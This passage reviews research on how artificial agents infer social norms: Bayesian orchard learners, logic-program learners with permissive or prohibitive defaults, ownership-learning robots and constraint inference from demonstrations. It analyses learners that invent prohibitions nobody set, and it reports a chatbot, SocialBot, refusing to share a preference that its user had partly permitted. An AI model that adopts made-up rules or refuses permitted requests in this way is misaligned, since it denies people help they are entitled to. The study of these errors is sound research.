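Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan varied the number of active norms and ran each condition 13 times. The table gives the scores after 300 steps. The last two columns are rough estimates, because the published scores are rounded averages over runs. Multiplying recall by the number of active norms gives the number of real norms adopted, and dividing that by precision gives the total number adopted.

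| Active norms | Precision | Recall | Real norms adopted | Surplus norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.6 | about 9 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 1.6 | about 12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 2.5 | about 11 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 3.3 | about 12 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 4.2 | about 9 |

With five active norms, the learner adopted about 13, of which four were real. With one active norm, it adopted about the same number of surplus norms, but precision was much lower, at 0.06, because there were fewer real norms to find.

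Longer observation made the learner less precise. These are the scores with five active norms:

| Steps observed | Precision | Recall | Real norms adopted | Surplus norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.3 | about 1 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.9 | about 4 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 4.0 | about 8 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 4.2 | about 9 |

In the second half of the episode, the learner gained about one real norm and five false ones. If its only problem had been adopting norms too early, it would have dropped the false ones as more evidence came in.

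The condition with no active norms would be the most direct test of whether a learner can recognise the absence of norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report zero for both precision and recall there. But recall is undefined when there are no norms to find, and precision is zero whether the learner adopts one false norm or twenty. The scores therefore don't show how many false norms the learner infers.

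These scores count norms, so they also don't measure how much the extra norms restricted the learner. The group earned more with the five norms than without them, and fewer of its apple fields dried out. But three of its four members already knew the right norms, and it was compared with a group that had no norms, not with one whose newcomer had learned the norms correctly.

### Prohibitions fulfilled by accident

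Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan inspected the runs and found two main causes of the over-learning. One is what they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner came to believe in a nonexistent norm that agents may not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty, so the learner never observed a violation.

A situation that never arises should not count as evidence for a norm, since the same behaviour is predicted with or without the norm. But this learner predicts behaviour by planning ahead, and an agent that expected a penalty for moving beside a filthy river would have an extra reason to keep the river clean. The learner may therefore have counted ordinary cleaning as evidence for a ban on movement.

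Even a tiny bias of this kind is enough for a false norm to reach the threshold. The three experienced agents perform 900 acts in 300 steps, so the norm only has to make each act, on average, 0.7% more probable than the alternative does.

The ban on movement is harmless while the river stays clean. If the river became very dirty, though, each step towards it would incur a penalty of 1, while fulfilling the obligation to clean it would earn only 1. An agent that believed in the ban and had to walk to the river would do better to stay where it was. In general, an accidental prohibition concerns circumstances the learner has never seen, so the learner can't tell in advance whether obeying it will be harmless.

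A regular habit can mislead a language model in a similar way. In *NormGym*, the test with hidden norms in simulated cafés, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. Nobody was punished for lacking it. The model still scored perfectly on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, both bans on leaving by a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban.

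### Norms that explain the same behaviour

The other cause is how the learner handles overlapping norms. With 68 candidate norms, there are 2^68 possible sets (about 3 × 10^20), far too many to compare. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore used a mean-field approximation, which keeps a separate probability for each norm. To update a norm's probability, the learner calculates how well that norm would explain the behaviour if it were the only one in force.

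This prevents explaining away, in which belief in one cause falls once another accounts for the observation. Suppose agents keep leaving their neighbours' apples alone. A ban on taking those apples would explain this, but so would another candidate, a ban on entering a neighbour's territory. Suppose also that each ban has a prior of 0.05, and that the behaviour is 1,000 times more probable if at least one ban holds than if neither does.

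| | Ban on taking apples | Ban on entering |
|---|---|---|
| Judged separately | 98% | 98% |
| Judged together | 51% | 51% |
| Judged together, after a sign announces the ban on taking apples | 100% | 5% |

A learner that judges the bans separately adopts both. One that judges them together takes into account that either ban alone would be enough to explain the evidence. Once the sign makes it sure of the ban on taking apples, the probability it gives the ban on entering falls back to the prior. The separate learner would still give the ban on entering a probability of 98%, because the sign doesn't cover entering.

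Judging the norms together would improve the learner's inference, but it could also turn an invented prohibition into a missed one unless the learner changes how it acts on its beliefs. Before the sign appears, the joint learner is 99% sure that at least one ban holds, but neither ban's probability reaches the threshold of 0.95. If the learner applies the threshold to each norm separately, it will obey neither and may take the apples.

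Some of the overlapping norms are redundant. The ban on taking apples from other territories implies eight narrower bans, such as one that applies only when fewer than three apples grow nearby. The cleaner's duty to clean the river at 30% dirt implies the same duty at 35%, 40% and so on. At least 14 of the 63 inactive candidates follow from the active ones like this. Adopting them doesn't restrict a learner any further, but each one counts as a mistake in the precision score. The scores don't show how many of the nine or so surplus norms were redundant.

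The two causes are related. If the learner could use the cleaning obligations to explain why the river stays clean, it would have less reason to infer a ban on moving beside a dirty river. This would not help when the real explanation is a habit or a feature of the environment that the learner has not considered.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest a compromise in which the learner first evaluates individual norms, then combines the results into probabilities for sets of norms. Doing this efficiently is still difficult. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of norm identification and lists scalability among the gaps in current methods.

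Language models also have trouble telling norms from the habits that accompany them, even when sanctions could help. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer model among agents that discussed exam questions. The others shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if it followed a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol in its messages. They also had unenforced habits, such as using the made-up word "velmish". Models that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, even when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying. Systems designed to attend to sanctions copied less but did not stop. An agent that treats every regularity as a norm will learn most of the real norms, along with many regularities that aren't norms.

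### A low prior on each norm is not a prior for few norms

Before it sees any data, the learner is nearly certain that the society has at least one norm, even though its prior of 0.05 for each norm looks parsimonious. If the 68 possible norms are independent, the probability that none holds is 0.95^68, or about 3%. The expected number of norms is 3.4, and the chance of five or more is about one in four.

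The empty set is still more probable than any other single set, but there are 68 sets with one norm and 2,278 with two, and the non-empty sets together are far more probable than the empty one. The grammar prior that Cranefield and Dhiman used gives "no norm" a probability of 0.5. To give the empty set the same probability, the orchard learner would need a prior of about 0.01 for each norm.

That change alone would probably not have prevented the over-learning. With a prior of 0.01, the odds of a norm must rise by a factor of about 1,850 instead of 361 to reach the threshold, which takes only about 28% more observations of the same strength. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.999 instead would take about two-thirds more observations. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, but if a false norm keeps gaining support, a stricter threshold only delays its adoption.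 A prior that directly penalised large sets of norms would not fit this learner either, because the learner never compares sets.

The main fault must be in how the learner weighs evidence. If its probabilities were well calibrated, at most about 5% of the norms it adopted would be false, but when five norms were active, 68% of those it adopted were surplus.

### The payment it failed to notice

The learner also made the opposite error, underestimating a norm. Its belief that the farmer must pay the cleaner rose from 0.05 to an average of only about 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer had to chase the cleaner with the apples, and often failed. The learner assumes that agents who know a norm will act on it effectively, so it often treated these failures as evidence that there was no obligation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that people regard many duties as binding even when they are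 hard to fulfil. They suggest that a better learner would distinguish failing to comply with a norm from having no norm to comply with.

The recall of 0.83 is about what the learner would score if it always found the other four norms and rarely found this one. So the norm the learner most clearly missed was an obligation, not a prohibition.

This is the reverse of the result for the robot that chooses among three zones, where an observer learns an obligation from fewer moves than a prohibition. In the zone calculation, both norms apply to every move. In the orchard, the prohibitions bind everyone, and hungry agents keep passing apples they would like to eat, while an obligation binds only one role, and only when something triggers it. Prohibitions can therefore be easier to learn from compliance than obligations when the forbidden act is tempting and opportunities for it are frequent.

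### Passing norms on

Prohibitions also passed between generations more easily than obligations. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put six agents in the orchard, two in each role. When an agent's lifespan ended, a newcomer with the same role replaced it and started with a prior of 0.05 for every norm. The ban on emptying the orchard survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not survive reliably with lifespans of 600 steps, although a newcomer in the earlier experiment had learned most of them within 300. The agents eventually forgot all their original obligations.

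A newcomer could learn prohibitions from all five other agents, but it could learn its role's obligations only from the one other agent in that role. In this experiment, each agent also chose which norms to obey by drawing a set at random every ten steps, in proportion to its beliefs, instead of using a threshold. This was worse for obligations than for prohibitions because obligations take time to carry out. An agent that gives a prohibition a probability of one half will obey it in half of all ten-step periods. If it gives the same probability to an obligation that takes two periods, it must draw that obligation twice in a row, so it will complete the task only a quarter of the time. Other agents then see less compliance and become less confident in the obligation.

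The result may therefore be due as much to the sampling method as to the difference between obligations and prohibitions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tracked only the five original norms, so the experiment doesn't show how many invented prohibitions the agents passed on with the real ones.

People can prevent some of these losses by talking. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) taught 1,348 participants procedures for sharing parking spots with a partner. When partners had learned different procedures and could not discuss them, they often simplified or lost them. The simplified versions left out turn-taking, for example, so one partner always got the better spot. When partners could talk halfway through, they mostly kept the complex procedures. The orchard agents can only watch each other, so an agent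 that abandons an obligation cannot explain that the norm still holds.

### Norms that nobody started

In their last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three newcomers in the orchard with no experienced agents to learn from. Each agent again drew a set of norms at random, this time every 15 steps. With the same low prior on each norm, the first draw is almost never empty, so the agents almost immediately start following arbitrary rules in a society that has none. Each agent assumes that the others are following shared norms, so it takes their behavior as evidence of those norms. It then draws the same norms more often, which gives the others more evidence.

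By the end of the runs, the agents had agreed on norms that no one had given them. A ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty emerged in about 8 of the 13 runs, and a ban on moving while facing east in about 6. (The appendix gives these figures as 0.61% and 0.46%, but with 13 runs they are presumably fractions, not percentages.) Nine of the ten most frequent norms listed there are prohibitions, although prohibitions make up less than half of the candidates. A few of the emergent norms had some use, such as a ban on taking an apple that has no others around it.

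Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the useless norms to the agents' built-in penalty for violating any norm they believe in, which sustains a norm whether or not it helps anyone. They expect agents would settle on better norms if they chose more strategically which ones to obey. They also cite an earlier argument that pointless rules can help stabilise a system of norms.

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) tried to weed out such norms by letting agents test them. In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, they adapted the orchard learner to a simulated clinic, based on records from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. They kept the approximation of judging each norm alone, but every 100 steps the agents tried out their norms and updated their beliefs based on the results. The agents had to distinguish two real protocols from six randomly chosen control norms. After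 5,000 steps, their average beliefs in the real protocols were 0.87 and 0.80, the highest of all the norms but below the 0.95 threshold used in the orchard.

The clinic simulation made this test fairly easy. Its two real protocols were both obligations, and it rewarded agents for following them and penalised them for not doing so. Testing would be less useful for a prohibition whose violation brings no immediate penalty, because an agent that tried the forbidden act might wrongly conclude that it was allowed.

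## Learning norms as logic programs

The Bayesian observers compare norms by their probability. Inductive logic programming (ILP) instead searches for a set of logical rules that fits labelled examples, and usually prefers the smallest set. It can therefore select "no rule" just because that is the shortest program.

*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes what an ILP learner starts with. Background knowledge consists of facts and rules the learner can use, such as which objects are food. Positive examples are cases where the target concept applies, and negative examples are cases where it doesn't. The learner looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one. Because there are infinitely many possible rules, the designer also restricts the language they are written in, for instance by listing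 the properties a rule may mention. The learner will therefore miss any prohibition that this language can't express.

ILP can learn from a few examples, and people can read and correct the rules it produces. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, add that people commonly regard ethical rules as default rules, which allow exceptions. Some logic programming languages can express such rules directly with the word "not".

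That "not" covers whatever the program can't derive, because ILP usually makes the closed-world assumption, which counts such claims as false. If the background facts don't list tea as a food, a program that permits everything except food will permit tea until someone adds the missing fact.

The closed-world assumption acts as a closure rule for norms. If a program defines "permitted", every act that can't be derived as permitted is forbidden (residual prohibition). If it defines "forbidden", every act that can't be derived as forbidden is permitted (natural liberty).

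### One reading room in two encodings

Suppose a learner knows that reading, typing and taking notes count as studying, that sandwiches, apples and crisps are food, and that a nap is neither.

First, let the program define "permitted", and let the learner see three permitted acts: reading, typing and taking notes. The shortest program that fits is

`permitted(X).`

where X stands for any act. This permits everything, including sandwiches. An empty program would be shorter still, but it would forbid all three examples.

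Now let the program define "forbidden", and let the learner see three forbidden acts: eating a sandwich, an apple and a bag of crisps. The shortest program that fits is

`forbidden(X).`

which forbids everything, including reading.

It may look as though the choice of predicate reversed the error, but the examples changed as well. The table separates the two.

| Program defines | Learner sees only permitted acts | Learner sees only forbidden acts |
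|---|---|---|
| permitted | `permitted(X).` Everything is permitted | Empty program. Everything is forbidden |
| forbidden | Empty program. Everything is permitted | `forbidden(X).` Everything is forbidden |

When all the examples are of one kind, they determine whether the learner permits too much or forbids too much, regardless of whether its program defines "permitted" or "forbidden". A learner that sees only compliance permits everything, so in this setting a preference for short programs does miss prohibitions. The choice of predicate decides the outcome only if the learner has no examples. The program is then empty, so it forbids everything if it defines "permitted" and permits everything if it defines "forbidden".

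Next, give each learner one counterexample. The first finds out that eating an apple is not permitted, and the second that reading is not forbidden. Each must now add a condition to its rule, and in both cases two programs are equally short. (The symbol `:-` means "if".)

| Program | Is a nap allowed? |
|---|---|
| `permitted(X) :- not food(X).` | Yes |
| `permitted(X) :- study(X).` | No |
| `forbidden(X) :- not study(X).` | No |
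| `forbidden(X) :- food(X).` | Yes |

The programs with "not" keep the original sweeping rule and add an exception. The first permits everything except food, and the third forbids everything except study. The other two replace the sweeping rule with a narrower one. All four give the same results for the acts the learners have seen but differ on naps.

At this stage, the answer about naps also depends on whether the language allows "not". If it does, each learner can reach either answer, depending on how it breaks ties. If it doesn't, only the second and fourth programs are available, and the answer follows from each learner's default. The learner that defines "permitted" forbids naps, and the learner that defines "forbidden" permits them.

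### Repairing the rules of a file-sharing community

*Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) uses ILP to correct rules a designer has already written. The designer supplies use cases, each of which lists a sequence of events and the violations that should or should not result. If the rules give the wrong result, the program searches for the fewest changes that would correct it. A change can delete a rule, add a fact, or add or delete a condition. This is also a preference for simplicity, but its default is the existing rules rather than an empty list.

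Their case study is a community whose members exchange blocks of a file. After downloading a block, a member must share one before downloading another, except that VIPs may download freely. Any download without permission counts as a violation, so the default is residual prohibition. The designer's draft has six rules, but it omits the VIP exception, and one rule contains a wrong variable name.

The use case consists of six downloads. Charlie, a VIP, downloads two blocks without sharing in between, which is allowed. At the end Alice does the same, which is a violation.

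To find exceptions, the program adds an "unless an exception applies" placeholder to every rule and marks every existing condition as deletable. It then looks for the smallest set of exceptions and deletions that gives the expected results. Here it added the condition `not isVIP(X)` to the rule that withdraws a member's permission after a download. Charlie's case was enough to produce this exception because the revised rules had to satisfy the use case exactly.

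The first revision also introduced a new error, because the program dealt with the wrong variable name by deleting the whole condition that contained it. As a result, the system counted members as downloading blocks they had never requested and reported unwanted violations at every step. The use case had ruled out only the particular violations it named.

The designer then specified that Alice's last download was the only violation, and that it should also count as misuse. With these additions, the program fixed the variable name, kept the exception for VIPs and added a rule that defines misuse. The search took 23 seconds.

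So a preference for small changes produced false violations. Deleting a condition broadened the definition of a download, and under residual prohibition every extra download needed a permission that nobody had given. More negative examples solved the problem.

Corapi and colleagues report no error rates, and the designer in this small example knew what the rules should be. They state that the revisions will converge on the intended rules if the language can express those rules and the designer provides a complete set of use cases, but they call this an ideal case.

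### A robot that learns whose things it may touch

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) chose the opposite default, so their robot may do anything its rules don't forbid. It learns only prohibitions, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means it must not throw away anything that belongs to someone.

The robot learns from instructions about particular objects as well as from general rules. When someone forbids an act on one object, the robot starts with a rule that forbids the act on all objects. It then tries adding conditions, such as the object's owner or colour, to find a version that covers as few allowed objects as possible. It adopts that version if the number of allowed objects covered is small enough.

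When someone allows an act on an object, the robot checks which of its rules forbid that act. For each such rule, the robot looks for an exception that includes this object and as few forbidden objects as possible, then subtracts the exception from the rule.

Two further procedures handle general rules that people state aloud. Tan and colleagues point out that people leave out details. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only the things they are using at the time. The robot therefore narrows a stated ban if the ban covers objects the robot already knows it may touch. It also narrows a stated permission before subtracting it from existing bans.

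The robot allows everything at first, but its search for a rule starts with an unconditional ban. If it has received only prohibitions, it has no reason to add conditions. In one demonstration, people stopped the robot from picking up three objects that belonged to someone and let it pick up one that belonged to nobody. It inferred a ban on picking up owned objects. Without the example of the unowned object, a ban on picking up anything would have fitted equally well.

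The main test was a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three norms: don't throw away owned blocks, don't pick up the second person's blocks, and don't collect red blocks. It received the correct permissions for all, half or a quarter of the blocks. (The text gives the middle condition as 75% in one place, but the results are for 50%.) In some trials, the robot was 40% to 80% certain of who owned what.

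The table gives accuracy followed by F1, each averaged over 100 trials. F1 combines precision and recall for the forbidden acts into one score, which is zero for a robot that forbids nothing.

| Condition | 20 blocks | 10 blocks | 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership certain | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.787 / 0.523 |
| Ownership uncertain | 0.889 / 0.840 | 0.842 / 0.724 | 0.761 / 0.519 |
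| No learning, everything allowed | 0.583 / 0.000 | 0.583 / 0.000 | 0.583 / 0.000 |

These scores don't separate missed prohibitions from invented ones, but the set-up makes both likely when the robot has few examples. Picking up is forbidden for only five blocks. If the robot receives permissions for five random blocks, there is a 19% chance that none of them is forbidden, and it will then learn no ban. Likewise, throwing away is allowed for only five blocks. There is a 19% chance that the robot's examples include none of these, and it could then learn a ban on throwing away any block.

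A baseline robot that forbade everything would have an accuracy of only about 0.42, but its F1 would be about 0.55, slightly higher than the learning robot's F1 with five blocks. F1 does not count correctly allowed acts, so it favours strict learners.

In a second experiment, the robot had to collect or throw away all the blocks that the norms allowed. After each wrong action or wrong refusal, it received the correct permission. It made an average of 6.30 mistakes when collecting and 6.32 when throwing away, whereas a robot that allowed everything and learned nothing would have made 8.75 and 15. A robot that always refused would have made only five mistakes on the second task, but it would have thrown nothing away.

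The full system tolerates some exceptions to its rules. It looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions it has received conflict with its current rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns which object. It still follows the instruction about the particular object, but it doesn't extend the exception to similar objects.

### Exceptions that count as noise

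A learner has reason to distrust a single odd example, which may be mislabelled. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes how ILP programs overfit by adding clauses for individual noisy examples, and proposes minimum description length as a remedy.

Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, built a learner on this principle called MaxSynth. It minimises

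cost = number of literals + false positives + false negatives

where a literal is one basic statement in a rule. For example, `permitted(X) :- not food(X).` has two literals.

In the reading room, `permitted(X).` has a score of 1 if it fits all the examples, and lower scores are better. One forbidden act raises the score to 2, because the program now makes one error. Adding a condition about food removes the error but adds a literal, so the two programs tie at 2. After a second forbidden act involving food, the program with the condition has the lower score. An exception that takes three extra literals to state needs four such examples before adding it lowers the score.

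The learner treats the rarer kind of example as noise, whichever predicate the program defines. If most examples are permitted acts, it misses prohibitions. For example, a program that defines "forbidden" stays empty after a single forbidden act, because the one error adds 1 to the formula's total and `forbidden(X) :- food(X).` would add 2. If most examples are forbidden acts, the learner ignores rare permissions, and its bans become too broad. As with the Bayesian priors, it eventually states an exception that keeps recurring. But the formula weights every error equally, even though a rare prohibition may concern something dangerous.

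Recent methods for learning default rules face the same trade-off. In *Abnormal Predicates*, Khan and Belle (2025) wanted a program to learn that birds fly, with exceptions for penguins, ostriches and dodos. Their rule learner has a significance test that penalises long rules, and they had to set its threshold to zero to get a rule that included every exception. A second stage then grouped the exceptions under a single predicate, "abnormal bird", which made the rule short again. They could remove the penalty safely because they constructed their own data. With mislabelled examples, the same setting could make the learner add exceptions that don't exist.

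FOLD-R++ makes the opposite trade-off. According to *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025), it learns a general rule, then learns the exceptions as sub-rules and, to prevent overfitting, prunes those that seem unnecessary. A rare but genuine exception may be hard to distinguish from one that should be pruned.

*Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a weight to each rule to show how certain it is. One of its algorithms finds a minimal program that fits the examples. In the paper's medical illustration, the algorithm can recover the missing rule that a vomiting patient takes medicine A unless the patient has taken medicine B. The learner has both positive and negative examples, while someone observing everyday compliance usually doesn't have both.

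Researchers now give language models a similar task. *ABD* (2026), a benchmark in first-order logic, presents default rules and small worlds in which some objects break them. The model must find a formula that picks out the abnormal objects. The preference for simplicity is part of the prompt, which specifies a concise formula.

### Learning from permitted acts alone

An observer of a well-behaved community sees only positive examples of what is permitted, which may not be enough to learn its norms. Gold showed in 1967 that a learner can't exactly identify even regular grammars, a simple class of grammar, from positive examples alone. Muggleton recounts this result in *Learning from Positive Data* and proves that a Bayesian learner can still learn logic programs approximately from positive examples, with an expected error as low as one likes.

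The learner needs a criterion that favors a narrower program when a broader one also fits. One option is to require the narrowest, as *Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Heap Predicates* (2025) does for rules that describe how programs store data in memory. Its algorithm returns the most specific rules, up to a size limit, that cover all the examples. Applied to norms, this approach would permit as little beyond the observed acts as the language allows, so the learner would tend to infer prohibitions that don't exist.

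The size principle offers a less extreme solution. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, point out that MaxSynth's scoring formula fails on positive examples alone, because the shortest program accepts everything and so makes no errors. They add to the score the number of bits needed to specify which examples the learner saw, out of all those the program covers. This number is larger for broader programs.

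Their worked example uses the digits 0 to 9. The learner sees three digits, all prime. A rule restricted to primes covers four digits, and there are four ways to choose three of them, so specifying the examples takes 2 bits. A rule that covered all ten digits would leave 120 possible choices, or 6.9 bits. Mentioning "prime" in the rule adds 2 bits, so the total description is still 2.9 bits shorter with the narrower rule.

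Sharma and colleagues compared the two cost functions on tasks from drug design, games and puzzles. An approximate version of their method was more accurate by 9.2 percentage points with only positive examples and by 25.9 points with only negative examples. The difference was not significant on the standard versions of the tasks, which mostly had balanced positive and negative examples.

The result for negative examples is more relevant to prohibitions, because a learner that is trying to define "forbidden" and sees only permitted acts has only negative examples. Under MaxSynth's formula, the empty program scores zero, the lowest and best possible score, so the learner always chooses it. Under the formula that Sharma and colleagues use, the empty program scores above zero. Suppose there are ten possible acts, and the learner has seen six of them, all permitted. If nothing is forbidden, specifying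 which six it saw takes 7.7 bits, because there are 210 ways to choose six acts from ten. If a rule forbids exactly the other four, specifying the six takes no bits, because they are the only permitted acts. The learner will therefore infer the ban if the rule takes less than 7.7 bits to state.

So a learner can strongly prefer short descriptions and still infer prohibitions from compliance, provided the description must account for which acts occurred. But if the four missing acts are merely unpopular, it wrongly infers a prohibition, as other learners that rely on the size principle do. None of the tasks involved norms, so the gains in accuracy don't show how often this error would occur in a real community.

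### When people state the norms

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, avoid the problem of missing examples by having people tell the program their norms. The program doesn't generalise from examples, so a preference for short rules doesn't affect what it learns. It still needs a default for acts nobody has mentioned.

They formalise both options with the "not" of logic programming. Prohibitive Closure forbids an act if the program can't prove it permitted, and Permissive Closure permits an act if the program can't prove it forbidden. They recommend the first for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and the second for simple ones, such as walking or sitting.

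The program also needs rules for conflicting statements, because people add exceptions as they go. If someone says "Do not share my medical records" and later "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking", the permission becomes an exception to the ban. If the permission comes first, the later, broader ban cancels it. If a ban and a permission overlap only partly, the ban applies where they overlap, whichever came first.

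Olson and colleagues tested a chatbot called SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues that covered every type of conflict. Users told SocialBot what they liked and who could know, and then another user asked about those preferences. SocialBot used Prohibitive Closure and answered every question correctly, according to labels the researchers had written. The test covered only one kind of act, sharing preferences.

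In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share any drink preferences with Socrates, then says that it may share preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer, though Plato may have meant the second statement as an exception to the first. The two statements overlap only partly, so the ban takes precedence. SocialBot would also refuse under Permissive Closure, so the default does not cause this refusal.

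## Inferring forbidden states from demonstrations

Robots can learn a task by watching someone do it well, but the demonstrator may be avoiding things that nobody has told the robot about. The learners described so far choose among rules written as logical statements. Learners in robotics more often infer a set of forbidden places or actions. They usually know the demonstrator's goal, so they can work out which shortcuts the demonstrator passed up.

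Much of this work builds on the method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019). The learner starts with a model of the environment that includes the possible states, the actions available in each, and the reward for taking them, and has to infer only the constraints. A constraint can forbid a state, an action, or a feature that several states or actions share.

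One of the paper's examples starts from a general model of driving that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. On a particular road, a driver might never exceed 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because the engine can't. The learner would infer both limits as constraints, so the method doesn't distinguish what is forbidden from what is impossible.

### Ruling out the paths nobody took

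Scobee and Sastry assume that demonstrators choose better paths more often, with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the path's total reward. If D is a set of N demonstrated paths and C is a set of constraints, then

P(D | C) = e^(total reward of the N paths) / Z(C)^N

as long as every demonstrated path obeys C. Otherwise the probability is zero. Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the paths that C allows.

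The numerator doesn't depend on C, so the learner can raise the likelihood only by shrinking Z(C), which means forbidding paths that the demonstrators could have taken but didn't. This is the size principle with each path weighted by its attractiveness. Forbidding a tempting shortcut therefore raises the likelihood far more than forbidding a pointless detour, which hardly changes it.

The learner begins with no constraints and adds one at a time. At each step it discards any candidate that a demonstration violates, then adds the candidate that removes the most probability from the remaining paths. A single violation in the demonstrations therefore rules out a real constraint, which Scobee and Sastry list as a limitation.

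Adding a ban on something the demonstrators didn't do never lowers the likelihood of their demonstrations. If the learner could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would maximize the likelihood by forbidding everything it hadn't seen. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by having the learner stop when the best remaining candidate ban would reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a chosen threshold, d. The KL divergence measures how poorly the model's predictions match the observed paths.

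### The stopping rule as a parsimony prior

Suppose the learner's model predicts that a share p of paths will pass through some cell. Forbidding the cell multiplies Z by 1 − p, which reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). With the threshold d at 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the learner forbids a cell only if its model predicts that more than 9.5% of paths will cross it.

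Formally, Scobee and Sastry give every set of constraints the same prior probability. They considered penalizing the number of constraints, but searching through every combination would take too long. Their stopping rule has a similar effect. It allows another constraint only if that constraint raises the likelihood of the N demonstrations by a factor of more than e^(N × d), just as if the prior divided a set's probability by that factor for each constraint in it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the preference for fewer constraints explicit by adding a penalty on the size of the constraint set to the objective.

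This prior grows stronger as evidence accumulates, unlike an ordinary one. With d at 0.1, the required factor is 2.7 after ten demonstrations and about 22,000 after a hundred. The Bayesian observer that starts from "no norm" eventually overcomes its prior, even when evidence is rare, but with this prior a constraint that affects too few paths stays below the threshold however many demonstrations the learner sees.

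In return, the rule guards against coincidences. Suppose a cell is allowed and lies on just enough paths to reach the threshold. The chance that N demonstrations all happen to miss it is e^(−N × d):

| Threshold d | Share of paths through the cell | Chance that 10 demonstrations miss it | Chance that 100 miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.7% | practically zero |

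So invented constraints should become rarer with more demonstrations and with a higher threshold. Scobee and Sastry found both trends in their first experiment.

That experiment used a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and shorter paths earn more reward. From 100 demonstrations, the learner correctly inferred constraints on features, actions and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would hardly ever make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the demonstrations closely, but a high proportion of its constraints were false.

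In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The learner had inferred the reward from earlier walks through the empty space. It detected the obstacle but marked only some of the obstacle's cells as forbidden, since those were enough to make visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three free cells. A lower threshold might have marked the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of more false constraints.

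### A forbidden cell that nobody has reason to enter

A small grid shows how a learner can miss a constraint permanently. In the diagram, S is the start, G is the goal, and X marks the two forbidden cells, B1 and B4.

```
4   .   X   .
3   .   .   .
2   .   .   .
1   S   X   G
    A   B   C
```

Suppose that agents can move up, down or right, that they never visit a cell twice, and that each step costs 1. The learner has seen enough trips that every allowed cell the demonstrators ever use has appeared at least once. With d at 0.1, it compares the cells that nobody has entered:

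| Cell | Expected share of trips, no constraints | Expected share once B1 is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 86.6% | – |
| B4 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| A4 and C4 | 0.7% each | 3.7% each |

The learner marks B1 as forbidden, which blocks the direct route. It then stops, because even B4 has an expected share below 9.5%. A million more trips from S to G would not change this. If the grid had a fifth row and the second forbidden cell were in that row, the expected share would be only 1.1%.

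*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for a related method. Forbidding an unvisited state on a good path greatly changes the likelihood, while forbidding one at the edge of the map barely changes it.

For the original task, missing the prohibition on B4 does little harm. A robot that takes the shortest route the learner allows will go through B2 and never come near B4. (A robot that picked routes at random, as the model assumes the demonstrators do, would cross B4 on about 6% of trips.) But if someone asks the robot to go from A4 to C4, the shortest route runs through B4, and the robot will break the rule on every trip. Its successful trips from S to G give no warning of this, because none of them entered B4.

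A threshold of 0.05 would have been low enough to detect the ban on B4. But if B4 had been allowed, there would have been a 53% chance that all ten demonstrations missed it, and the learner might then have wrongly inferred a ban.

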